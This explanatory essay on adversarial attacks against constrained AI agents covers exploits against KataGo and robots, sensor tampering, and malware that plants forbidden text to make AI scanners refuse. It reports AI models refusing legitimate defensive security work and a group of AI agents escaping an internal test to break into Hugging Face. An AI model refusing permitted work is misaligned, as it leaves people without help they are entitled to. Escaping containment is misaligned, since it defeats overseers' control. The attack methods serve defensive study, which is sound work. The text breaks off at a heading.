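An adversarial policy is a strategy trained to beat one particular agent, the victim, by acting in their shared environment, without altering the victim or its sensors. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) train one by freezing the victim so that it stops learning. This leaves the attacker with a single-agent learning problem, as in Timbers and colleagues' tests of exploitability. The attacker plays the victim repeatedly, and its reward depends only on the result, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a draw.

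The attacker has to see how the victim acts, but it doesn't need the victim's code. Freezing the victim is also realistic. Developers of safety-critical systems usually freeze a model after testing it, because further training could introduce new faults.

Gleave and colleagues attacked simulated humanoid robots that had learned by self-play over at least 680 million time steps. They trained the attacking agents for 20 million steps, which took about eight hours on four processor cores. In one game, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. An ordinary blocker won 47 per cent of games. The adversarial blocker won 86 per cent without standing up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without any contact.

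To find out why, the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner. The runner then did worse against the ordinary blocker, which won 78 per cent of games, but beat the adversarial one in 99 per cent. Seeing the adversarial blocker's body had caused the runner's falls. Unfamiliar behaviour alone doesn't explain them, because blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1 per cent of games.

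The trick doesn't work in every game. In simulated sumo, a wrestler that falls over loses, so the attacker learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88 per cent of matches while trying to tackle it. Against two other victims, the attacker won 62 and 45 per cent of matches, fewer than ordinary opponents won.

Training the runners further against the adversarial blocker cut the blocker's win rate from 87 to about 10 per cent. Gleave and colleagues then trained new attackers against the improved runners. The new attackers won at least as often as the first one had, but by a different method, which was to trip the runners by lying in their way. The extra training seems to have stopped the runners from getting confused without making them harder to trip.

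An attacker can also discover how to make an agent passive. In *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a simulated robot had to carry two boxes to a cart while a simulated human moved nearby. The robot had trained with a human who moved at random. A second simulated human then trained against the finished robot, solely to lower its reward. In one episode, this second human made the robot freeze by loitering near a corner, a tactic it had learned in training.

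### Two ways to beat KataGo

The humanoid robots weren't especially good at their games, so their weaknesses might have come from a lack of skill. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) therefore attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program.

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid. They capture stones by surrounding them and score points for territory. Before each move, KataGo explores possible continuations, and the number of positions it examines is its number of visits. With 4,096 visits per move, it plays much better than any human. Wang and colleagues' attackers could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see its weights.

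The first attacker trained against KataGo exploited the way a game of Go ends. A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and the game ends when both players pass. The attacker secured a small corner and scattered stones through the much larger area that KataGo controlled. Human players would normally agree that such stones are dead and remove them. Under the computer rules KataGo had trained with, the stones stay on the board and KataGo scores no points for the area around them. KataGo passed too early, the attacker passed in reply, and the attacker won on points. The attacker was trained with 0.13 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo played without search.

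Wang and colleagues then added a hard constraint that stopped KataGo from passing while it had a legal move outside completely secure territory. The passing attacker lost all 1,000 games against this patched version. The constraint made KataGo only slightly weaker in normal play, where it won 461 of 1,000 games against the unpatched version when both used 2,048 visits. Banning a move can help a player who keeps misusing it, even though the ban can't raise the value of a zero-sum game to that player.

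The patch fixed only one weakness. A new attacker, trained against the patched version, lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often the estimate fell only one move before the capture. This cyclic attack won 95.7 per cent of games against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits, and 97.3 per cent against the unpatched one.

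More search helped the defender, but the attacker still won 72 per cent of 50 games against it at 10 million visits, a setting at which a single move can take over an hour on a good home computer. The attacker was nonetheless a poor Go player and lost to human amateurs.

Humans could copy the cyclic attack. One of Wang's co-authors, an expert Go player, studied the attacker's games and then, without computer help, won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The expert also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, enough for a human professional to beat almost anyone.

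### New attackers against new defences

KataGo's developers responded by adding cyclic positions to its training. From December 2022, 0.08 per cent of its practice games started from such positions, and the share later rose to a few tenths of a per cent. By May 2023, the original attacker couldn't win any of 50 games against a new network that used only 32 visits. But after the attacker trained further, it won 47 per cent of games against the same network at 4,096 visits.

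Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence on later networks in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* and also tried two other defences. In one, a KataGo network and an attacker took turns training for nine rounds, and the network played 18 per cent of its practice games against the latest attacker. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They then trained new attackers against each defended program. The table includes a result at 65,536 visits from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the same research.

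| Defended program | New attack | Visits per move | Attacker won |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Cyclic, from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
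| Nine rounds of training | Cyclic, trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The May 2024 network lost more often than the December one at the same number of visits, but it faced a different attacker, so the two results don't show that KataGo got worse.

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly let the attacker capture two stones, then could not take a stone back because of a rule against repeating earlier positions. This attack is harder for people to copy. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, a website with records of the games, the attack requires more precision as KataGo searches more.

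The nine rounds of training gave partial protection. The final network beat all eight earlier attackers. The separately trained attacker won 81 per cent of games when the network used 512 visits, a setting at which KataGo is already superhuman, but almost always lost at 4,096 visits. Training that attacker took less than 5 per cent of the compute used to train the network. The cyclic attacks differed in details such as the size of the ring and the stones inside it. People find all the variants about equally easy to handle, but the networks' defences didn't carry over well from one variant to another.

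Tseng and colleagues conclude that a fixed attack is easy to defend against, but an attacker that can keep training is not. A more recent result from software security fits this pattern. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026), an attacking agent won 115 of the 117 rounds in which a defending agent had changed the program's source code. In one round, a test confirmed that the patch had stopped the original attack, but the attacker read the patch and found another way in. Many of the 117 rounds came from the same continuing sessions, so they are not independent trials.

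### Go programs in 2026

Since these attacks, KataGo has released transformer-based networks, in summer 2026. AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* reports that they give significantly stronger analysis at almost the same speed, but this doesn't show whether they can withstand a cyclic attack. The transformer that Tseng and colleagues trained couldn't, although it was a different and weaker network. Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, an undated interview with KataGo's creator, still lists circular groups among the things Go programs struggle with.

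People can also beat KataGo without a trick if they get a head start. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it 2–1 in a match with a two-stone handicap, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). He won the deciding game by avoiding fights and building solid territory. By contrast, the cyclic attack let a much weaker player win while giving KataGo a nine-stone handicap.

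Smaller games allow stronger guarantees. Li and Huang's program played a form of poker small enough that it could check its own worst case. Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, too many to search completely, so a failed attack may just mean that the attacker needed more training. Tseng and colleagues suggest that the methods behind strong poker and Stratego programs, which aim more directly at an equilibrium, might produce more robust Go players.

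### Strong on average, weak in the worst case

If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, and each side plays each colour equally often, the value of Go to each side is 0. The opponent won 97.3 per cent of games, so KataGo's exploitability at 4,096 visits was at least 0.946, close to the maximum of 1. In a tournament against ordinary opponents, KataGo would have looked almost unbeatable. The touchdown robot's low exploitability was estimated from that kind of tournament.

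Neither KataGo nor the humanoid robots had safety constraints when the attackers first beat them. Their defeats show that an agent can be very strong on average and still highly exploitable, but not that safety constraints cause exploitability. To test that, researchers could train two agents that differ only in their constraints, then give attackers the same amount of training against each.

There is still reason to expect a constraint to create a weakness that an attacker can find. A constrained agent responds predictably near its limit, for example by braking, and an attacker rewarded only for winning will repeat whatever triggers a useful response. The attacker doesn't need to know that the constraint exists.

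### Working out a limit from behaviour

An observer can also try to identify the rule itself. Inverse constraint learning methods infer an agent's hidden limits from examples of its behaviour. The observer assumes a goal for the agent and calculates how it would act if nothing were forbidden. The observer then looks for actions that would serve this goal but that the agent never takes, and picks the rule that best explains their absence. Adding that rule changes the predicted behaviour, so the observer can repeat the comparison to look for further rules.

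Suppose a hospital robot earns more reward for faster deliveries and can take either a 20-second corridor through a busy ward or a 35-second corridor that avoids it. Without any limit, it would choose the slower corridor only one time in ten, because of occasional errors. Five slow trips in a row would then happen by chance only once in 100,000 cases, so the observer who sees this can be fairly confident that something is keeping the robot out of the ward.

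It is harder to tell why the robot stays out of the ward. It may have a rule never to enter the ward, or a rule to stay a metre away from people. It may also have no rule, and have learned to avoid the ward after early collisions in training. Watching it when the ward is empty would help to separate the first two explanations. Observation can't reveal a limit that never changes the robot's behaviour.

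An attacker that can provoke the agent learns faster than one that only watches. Suppose a robot always brakes when someone comes within a certain distance, and the attacker knows only that this threshold is between 0 and 3.2 m. The attacker approaches to 1.6 m. If the robot brakes, the threshold is at least 1.6 m, and if it doesn't, the threshold is shorter. Each test halves the remaining range, so five tests locate the threshold to within 10 cm. If the robot's responses vary, the attacker has to repeat each test, but the same method works.

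The attacker often doesn't need to know why the robot brakes. If one robot stops at 1.5 m because it learned to be cautious and another stops there because of a rule, both give up the same space. The difference matters only later, because retraining could remove the learned caution but not the rule.

### Why aim at a violation?

An attacker can try to lower the agent's reward or to make it break its safety rules. Causing a violation may win the contest outright, as in the touchdown game. In other settings, a violation may do more damage than a defeat. For example, a delivery company would barely notice if its robots took 10 per cent longer, but it might have to withdraw them all if one injured someone.

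The attack that most harms a robot's results can differ from the one that most harms its safety. Suppose a robot is defending a line. Against an attacker that runs around it, the robot stops only 20 per cent of attacks but never collides. Against one that lunges at it, the robot stops 70 per cent of attacks but causes a collision in 30 per cent.

If the developer combines the two into one score by subtracting a penalty λ for each collision, the robot averages 0.2 against the runner and 0.7 − 0.3λ against the lunger. An attacker that minimises this score will run if λ is below about 1.67 and lunge if it is higher. The robot will then train against only one of the two threats.

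Ganguly and colleagues, who pointed out this mismatch, designed a training method to address it. The method penalises the agent heavily when it falls short of its safety requirement, and not at all when it meets it. It also learns a model of how the agent and its adversary jointly affect what happens next, and allows for errors in that model. Under certain technical conditions, the average violation per episode shrinks towards zero as training continues, even though extra safety in one episode can't cancel a violation in another.

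Tests of the method used two standard control problems. In the first, a cart had to balance a pole while an adversary disturbed the cart's speed and the pole's rotation. The new method kept the cart within its safety limit, while a similar method with no constraint exceeded the limit from about the 1,000th episode. In the second, the task was to keep a pendulum upright, and the unconstrained method earned more reward but stayed in the unsafe range. Both tasks are far simpler than a contest with a rival that has its own goals.

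Developers can use attacks on safety to make an agent more robust, as they did when training the touchdown robot's safety filter. *Keep on Going* (2025) describes a similar approach for humanoid robots, in which the attacker earns its own reward for causing safety failures. The paper argues that an attacker trained only to minimise the robot's reward may stop improving, so the robot learns to resist only a weak opponent.

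An attacker may also benefit when the agent responds safely and violates no safety constraint. The robot that froze near the corner is one example, and language models that refuse requests give attackers a similar opportunity.

### Tampering with sensors is a different attack

Much of the research on attacking safe agents assumes that the attacker can change the data the agent receives, which is more power than an ordinary opponent has. Gleave and colleagues point out that another driver can affect what a car's camera sees by moving their own car, but can't make a building disappear.

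*Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jiang and Kong, 2026) studies attacks on teams of agents that cooperate under safety limits. The attacker slightly alters the sensor readings of a few agents. It works out which actions by those agents would cause the most trouble, assuming that their teammates will try to compensate, then looks for small changes to the readings that will produce those actions. The attacker needs full access to the agents' policies and to the networks that estimate their future rewards or safety costs.

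In a simulated hand-manipulation task with six agents, one team had an average reward of 618.7 and a safety cost of 0 when nobody interfered. After the attacker altered three agents' readings, the safety cost rose to 21.4 but the reward stayed about the same (626.6), so someone monitoring only reward wouldn't have noticed the attack. Random changes to the readings caused no safety cost, so the damage came from choosing the changes carefully.

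Zhu and colleagues build on two earlier attacks on single safe agents. Max-Cost steers the agent towards the actions with the highest predicted safety cost. Max-Reward steers it towards the actions with the highest predicted reward, which can also be dangerous because a constrained agent often gives up reward to stay within its safety limit, and pushing it to earn more can push it over that limit. The agent appears to be improving to anyone watching only its reward, so Zhu and colleagues recommend monitoring safety as well, and comparing the safety cost the agent predicts with the actual cost.

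They also argue that safety rules make agents easier to attack, because agents that coordinate to stay within shared limits become more predictable. This is plausible, but they attacked only teams with safety constraints, so their experiments can't show that the constraints made the teams more vulnerable.

### How long can a constraint stay secret?

Secrecy lasts longest when a limit rarely affects what the agent does. Five tests revealed the braking distance in the earlier example because the robot reacted every time. Suppose instead that a car keeps going once in every million times someone steps out, as in the threat that Schelling described. To be 95 per cent sure that it keeps going less often than that, an observer would have to see it stop about 3 million times in a row. This secrecy protects a car that sometimes keeps going, but if the car always stops, a pedestrian needs far fewer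 observations to become confident enough to step out.

Whether an attacker finds a weakness also depends on how many attempts it can make. The humanoid attackers needed 20 million time steps, which would be about 111 hours of continuous play if each step lasted a fiftieth of a second. An attacker would need access to a real robot for days, and the owner would probably notice, but it could do the same work overnight against a copy on its own computer. A company that sells its robots or publishes its model therefore can't expect secrecy to last long.

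An agent is somewhat protected if attackers have to practise on a different one. The cyclic attacker, which had trained only against KataGo, won 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. But human players who understood the attack adapted it and beat several programs whose inner workings they couldn't inspect. Zhu and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that an attacker could also train a substitute from a hidden agent's observed behaviour and prepare the attack on that.

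Another option, proposed by Tseng and colleagues, is to keep updating the agent while attackers are still learning, so that they are always practising against an old version. This conflicts with the usual practice of testing a safety-critical system and then freezing it, since each update would need new tests. Updates also can't hide a hard constraint for long. An update may change how a robot manoeuvres, but if the robot still has to brake for people, an attacker who knows that can exploit it in the new version.

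A stronger defence is a strategy that works even if the opponent knows it. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, a player can announce that they choose each move with equal probability and lose nothing, as long as nobody can predict the next move. Under a safety constraint, the best such strategy may guarantee less, but the opponent can't push the agent below that guarantee by discovering the constraint. A developer can check how close an agent comes to this by giving the attackers used in testing a description of the constraint, so that they don't have to discover it during training.

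## How do attackers turn an AI system's refusals against its users?

An attacker hardly needs repeated trials to learn what a language model will refuse, because the main forbidden subjects are common knowledge. A refusal here means that the model declines a request on safety grounds. Either the model itself has learned to decline, or a guardrail, a separate safety layer that monitors the model's input and output, replaces the answer when it detects something forbidden.

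A model can hurt a security team by mistaking a defender's honest request for an attack and refusing it. An attacker can also deliberately plant material to make the defender's model refuse to continue. The two problems need different remedies.

### Defenders refused by mistake

Defenders and attackers use the same vocabulary. Someone removing a malicious program has to ask how it works, and so does someone who wants to copy it.

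*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 requests from the US National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect live computer systems against professional attackers. All the requests were legitimate, but the AI models refused 12.2 per cent of them. They refused 43.8 per cent of requests for system hardening (closing weak points before an attack), 34.3 per cent of those for malware analysis and none of those for log analysis.

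Saying the work was authorised didn't help. The models refused 21.8 per cent of requests that mentioned authorisation or the competition, and 11.6 per cent of the others. When Campbell and colleagues had those mentions removed from the same requests, the rate fell to 13.7 per cent. They suggest that models have learned to distrust such statements because attackers often make them falsely. Removing the mentions sometimes changed other details too, so the mentions may not account for the whole difference.

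These figures probably overstate the problem. A program labelled the answers by searching for set phrases, including "potentially malicious", which a helpful answer about malware might well contain. In a check of 200 answers, the program counted 50 per cent as refusals and human readers counted 35 per cent. The three models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, also date from 2024.

Newer models show a different pattern. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested models on two kinds of security exercise. In the attacking exercises, the model had to break into a practice system and find a hidden code. In the defensive ones, it searched a fictional company's logs to work out what intruders had done. The table shows how many runs involved a refusal.

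| Model | Attacking runs (of 117) | Defensive runs (of 93) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 117 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 10 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 39 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 106 | 0 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 0 | 0 |

The low refusal rates on the defensive exercises are encouraging for people who investigate logs, but log analysis was also the task that the 2024 models never refused. The exercises didn't cover hardening, where those models did worst. The attacking exercises were also legitimate, since security staff use them for training.

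Accidental refusals can also affect tasks that have little to do with security. In *GlobeBench*, Saban, Bannur and colleagues (2026) asked 20 models to predict how software, games and other simulated environments would respond to an action. Claude Fable 5 refused 1,309 of the 1,632 tasks and Claude Opus 5 refused 1,044, almost always because of safeguards against cyberattacks. Their successors, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, refused 668 and 675, which is still about two tasks in five.

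### Locked out during an investigation

In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The company noticed the intrusion with the help of language models that sort its security alerts. It then had to work out the intruder's actions from a log of more than 17,000 events.

Hugging Face staff first sent the material to leading models hosted by other companies, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The work meant submitting large amounts of real attack commands and code, and the providers' guardrails blocked it. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reports that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable and that they "refused a large part of that work".

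Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, so no outside provider could block the analysis, and the stolen passwords and keys in the logs stayed inside the company. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that the attacker was a group of its own models, which had escaped from an internal test of their hacking skills.

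The blocked work mattered because the intruder had encrypted much of its traffic. GLM-5.2 helped decipher most of it, according to the company's later timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that decryption revealed. A company that relied on that search couldn't have been sure of replacing the rest.

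It's less clear how much harm the refusals did. Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* says that switching models delayed the response. Hugging Face doesn't say by how long, but it does say that AI let it finish in hours what would usually take days. Hugging Face was also unusually well prepared, since running open-weight models is part of its business. A hospital or a small firm might have had no alternative ready.

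Fable refused only 5 of 93 defensive runs in the tests by Kassianik and colleagues, where it searched the logs of an old exercise a piece at a time. Its refusals at Hugging Face came when the company submitted live attack code in bulk. A low refusal rate in a practice investigation may therefore be a poor predictor of refusals in a real one. The SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* advises security teams to test hosted models on real malicious material before an incident, and to keep a local model in reserve.

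People quickly used the incident to argue against guardrails. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, said that guardrails had "impaired defensive security", according to Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, who has a commercial interest in open models, said that defenders can't have tools that refuse to examine malicious code during an incident. But his company wrote in its own disclosure that the episode "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

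### Refusals that an attacker provokes

Nobody at Hugging Face suggested that the intruder had planned the lockout. Some malware authors, however, now try to cause one.

Many companies have a language model read unfamiliar software before they install it. In June 2026, the security firm Socket found malicious software packages containing text that had no effect on how the program ran. The text seemed intended for an AI scanner and covered topics that a model would refuse to discuss. A scanner that refused might never report the malicious code. The packages belonged to a wave of attacks that affected 23 package versions on PyPI, the main public library of Python software, according to SC Media's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hades variant affects 23 PyPI package versions*.

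The security company ESET found the same idea, which it named GuardBreaker, in an attack on a Ukrainian target by the Russia-aligned group UAC-0099. ESET doesn't report that the attempt fooled any scanner.

*The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* (Cohen, 2026) provides better evidence that the trick can work. Cohen's team at the security company JFrog gave a real malware sample to several models. Claude's guardrail blocked the analysis however the team supplied the file, and Google's Gemini blocked it when the team used its API. Gemini's chatbot, ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a locally run Qwen model read the file to the end and reported the malicious code.

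In the blocked cases, the model had often begun to describe the suspicious code before the guardrail deleted its answer. The attacker got these answers blocked without deceiving the model about the file, because the guardrail checked the whole input, including the part the attacker had written.

The test shows that the trick could silence some AI scanners in June 2026, but none of these reports identifies an organisation that let malware in because of it. Cohen warns that the results will change as companies adjust their guardrails. Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026) quotes Socket's report, which calls the text a practical trick against naive systems that rely on a language model first. Conventional methods, such as searching for known patterns or watching what a program does, still worked, so silencing the model doesn't necessarily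 defeat the defence.

The trick resembles charging at the touchdown robot to make it brake, because the opponent creates a situation in which the agent's own safety rule blocks its best move. The robot still stays on the field, but a scanner that refuses may leave no defender.

### What should happen when the checker declines to answer?

Suppose a company scans 10,000 files a day, and ten are malicious. The scanner mistakenly refuses 1 per cent of the harmless files, about 100, and all ten malicious files contain text that makes it refuse.

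If the company's software treats "no answer" as "nothing found", all ten malicious files get through. If it blocks every file the scanner refuses, it stops all ten but also about 100 harmless ones. An attacker could then disrupt the company by adding the same text to a harmless package it depends on.

The company can instead send the 110 refused files for further checks. About one in eleven of them is malicious, compared with one in a thousand of all the files it scans, so in this example a refusal is a good reason to examine a file more closely. Cohen recommends treating a refusal as a missing result and passing the file to conventional analysis, an isolated test machine or a person. ESET also says that a lack of output should trigger further checks.

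Those further checks have to be at least as good as the scanner they replace, or an attacker can still gain by provoking a refusal. Suppose the scanner catches 80 per cent of malicious files that don't provoke a refusal. If the further checks catch only 60 per cent, provoking one raises a malicious file's chance of getting through from 20 to 40 per cent. If they catch 95 per cent, the chance falls to 5 per cent, and the attacker does better to leave out the text that triggers the refusal.

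The company's analysts also need enough capacity to check the refused files. If they can examine 150 files a day, an attacker who submits several hundred harmless files with the same text can bury the malicious ones in the queue. Holding refused files until someone has checked them would keep the company safe but delay software its staff are waiting for.

### Several checkers instead of one

ESET argues that no language model should have sole authority to declare code safe. With several checkers, one refusal needn't end the inspection, but the benefit depends on how independent the checkers are of one another.

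If three checkers each miss 10 per cent of malicious files and their errors are unrelated, all three will miss only one malicious file in a thousand. But if all three refuse the same subjects, one piece of text can make them all refuse to check a file. Models from different companies share many of their limits, although their guardrails didn't always react alike in Cohen's test. Pattern searches and isolated test machines provide more independence, because text can't make them refuse. But they have other weaknesses, such as missing code disguised to avoid known patterns, which is why companies added language models.

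Cisco Talos suggests that companies set up a system that automatically passes refused requests to a less restricted model they control. This would have suited Hugging Face, whose problem was getting any answer at all. Companies could also rent computing capacity for a model of their choice, or share a model with other organisations in their industry. But suitable hardware is expensive and scarce, and members of a shared scheme might all need it at once during a large attack. Cisco Talos also advises companies to measure how often their models refuse, to learn how much they need a fallback.

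### Verified access for defenders

AI companies have mostly responded by checking who the user is. OpenAI started its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026 with automated identity checks for individuals. In April, it began extending the programme to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. It also released GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refuses legitimate security work less often and can analyse compiled programs without their source code.

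OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) says that access "should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards". OpenAI's application form requires organisations to explain how they plan to use the models and to accept extra terms. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program blocks risky security work by default but lets defenders apply for an exemption, according to the website Yage (2026).

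Kassianik and colleagues tested OpenAI's models before and after their account passed the programme's first tier of verification. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 9.4 per cent of the attacking exercises before verification and refused to complete the rest. After verification, it solved 87.2 per cent.

Sol's score on the defensive exercises fell over the same period, from 91.4 to 78.8 per cent. It had refused none of those exercises before verification, so something besides refusals must have changed, and that could have affected its attacking score too. Kassianik and colleagues don't attribute the differences to verification alone. The results suggest that verified users can get much more help with tasks that look like attacks, but don't show that verification improves a company's defences.

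OpenAI added Hugging Face to its verification programme only after the incident, too late for the first days of the investigation. A company that doesn't apply until it's under attack may face the same delay.

Yage points out that verifying users also does little against provoked refusals. Verification establishes that the user is a genuine defender, but the scanner still has to read a file written by someone else. A programme that relaxes the limits on security work may keep the limits on other dangerous subjects, and an attacker can plant text about one of those to provoke a refusal.

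### The case for keeping refusals

Removing the limits for everyone would end both problems for defenders, but it would also help attackers who use hosted models. Whether refusals are worth keeping therefore depends largely on how much they hinder those attackers.

Some older models hindered attackers very little. In *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*, Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026) inserted vulnerable test pages into real websites and told eight models to attack the sites. Six refused at most 5 per cent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused none of these attacks, yet it refused every exercise in which a harmless practice page had the address of a real website.

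The newest models in the tests by Kassianik and colleagues were far stricter, and Fable 5 refused every attacking exercise. But an attacker could use an open-weight model instead. DeepSeek v4 Flash refused nothing and solved 86.4 per cent of those exercises, close to GPT-5.5's 94.1 per cent. Cisco Talos reports that state-backed groups banned from hosted models have already moved to models they run themselves. Refusals can still deter attackers who lack the money or skill to run their own models, and they matter more if hosted models have a larger lead on harder attacks.

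Guardrails can also stop an AI system that causes harm without a human attacker directing it. OpenAI had switched off its usual protections for the test that led to the Hugging Face intrusion. It later wrote in a technical report that the guardrails in its public products would have identified the incident as unsafe.

A more selective policy might keep most of this protection. Jones and colleagues note that an AI agent can't reliably verify a claim of authorisation, so trusting everyone who claims to be a defender would be risky. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging a request by its technical content instead of the user's stated intention. The framework weighs how much an answer would help an attack, and how dangerous and technically complex that attack would be, against the answer's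 value to defenders and how often legitimate users need it.

Under such a policy, a model could explain which passwords an intruder had stolen but refuse to write a new break-in tool. That explanation would have helped Hugging Face a great deal and told the intruder almost nothing new. Requests to explain exactly how a captured attack works are harder to judge, because a defender needs the explanation to fix the vulnerability, but another attacker could use it to break in elsewhere.

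## What does a limit on retaliation do to deterrence?

A limit on retaliation can weaken deterrence, in which the prospect of a damaging response keeps an opponent from acting. Deterrence works only if the defender is able and willing to respond and the opponent believes the defender is both.

Suppose an opponent would gain 10 points by attacking and lose 40 if we responded. It can expect to lose points overall if it thinks a response is more than 25 per cent likely. A rule that caps the loss from a response at 20 points raises this threshold to 50 per cent. A rule that forbids any response in some cases instead makes a response less likely. The opponent acts on what it believes, so a limit it doesn't know about doesn't weaken deterrence, but a false rumour of a limit can lead it to attack.

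### How much retaliation is enough?

The following game is an illustration with invented numbers, not a model of any real conflict. Ann and Ben play a prisoner's dilemma over and over. In each round, both choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect, with these payoffs (Ann's first):

| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ann cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Ann defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

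In a single round, Ann and Ben each earn more by defecting, whatever the other does. Over many rounds, each can threaten to answer a defection by defecting from then on. Now suppose a rule caps Ann's probability of defecting in any round at c, while Ben has no such limit.

If Ben defects and Ann punishes him as hard as the rule allows, he gets 1 point with probability c and 5 otherwise, an average of 5 − 4c. He would get less by cooperating, so this is the lowest average she can force on him. Mutual cooperation earns him 3, so her threat can deter him only if 5 − 4c is below 3, which means c must be above 1/2.

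Ben must also care enough about the future. Let γ be the weight he gives the next round compared with the current one. By defecting, he gains 2 points at once but loses 4c − 2 in every later round. The later losses equal or outweigh the gain if γ is at least 1/(2c).

| Ann's limit, c | Ben's average under punishment | Lowest γ for equal cooperation | Most equal lasting deal (Ann, Ben) |
|---|---|---|---|
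| 1 (no limit) | 1 | 0.50 | 3, 3 |
| 0.75 | 2 | 0.67 | 3, 3 |
| 0.6 | 2.6 | 0.83 | 3, 3 |
| 0.4 | 3.4 | None is enough | 2.4, 3.4 |
| 0.2 | 4.2 | None is enough | 1.2, 4.2 |

Ann can therefore give up a quarter of her power to retaliate and still keep peace on equal terms, as long as Ben is reasonably patient. If c is below 1/2, she can still have peace, but on worse terms. At c = 0.4, Ben can average 3.4 by always defecting, so he won't accept less. If both players are very patient, they can cooperate in four rounds out of five and let Ben defect unpunished in the fifth, which gives Ben an average of 3.4 and Ann 2.4. Ann has reason to agree because she averages only 0.4 without a deal, and Ben may use that to demand more than 3.4. More generally, Ben has to defect unpunished in at least a share 1 − 2c of the rounds, which leaves Ann at most about 6c.

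The result changes if the limit of 0.4 binds both players. If both defect as often as it allows, each averages 2.44 points, less than the 3 they get from cooperating, so sufficiently patient players (γ of at least 0.78) can again cooperate in every round. The mutual limit removes the power that the one-sided limit gives Ben to demand concessions from Ann in return for cooperating, and both players lose less if cooperation breaks down.

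### Threats that leave something to chance

Ann loses nothing by punishing Ben, since she earns more by defecting against a defector than by cooperating with one. But retaliation between states often harms the retaliator too, and the opponent knows it. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, describes this as a built-in implausibility of threats. A threatener can overcome it by making a binding commitment or putting up a forfeit, as Schelling's house buyer did. Ellsberg's other two techniques are leaving the victim unsure what would be rational, and seeming or being irrational.

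Schelling's solution in *The Strategy of Conflict* was the threat that leaves something to chance, like the threat from a car that very occasionally keeps going. Someone in a rowing boat can't credibly threaten to capsize it and drown everyone, including themselves. But they can rock it, so that the other passengers have to consider the risk of an accident nobody wants.

Suppose a rival wants a piece of territory that is worth 5 points to it and 20 to the defender, and each side would lose 1,000 points in an all-out war. The defender wouldn't choose such a war to save 20 points, so its threat to start one isn't convincing. But it may be able to threaten a limited military response that has a 1 per cent chance of escalating into all-out war. Each side would then lose 10 points on average, which is more than the rival would gain from the territory but less than the defender would lose by giving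 it up. The same is true of any risk between 0.5 and 2 per cent.

How a safety constraint affects this threat depends on what the constraint limits. A state that has forbidden itself to start an all-out war deliberately can still make the threat, because it never has to decide to start one. But if the state may accept no more than a 0.1 per cent risk of such a war, it can't make the threat. The rival would lose only 1 point on average from the state's response, so it would invade.

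Limiting risk in this way makes good sense because the threat works only if the danger is real, and that danger accumulates from one crisis to the next. If each crisis carried a 1 per cent risk of all-out war, about 70 crises would bring an even chance of at least one such war.

### Can one rightly intend a retaliation that would be wrong?

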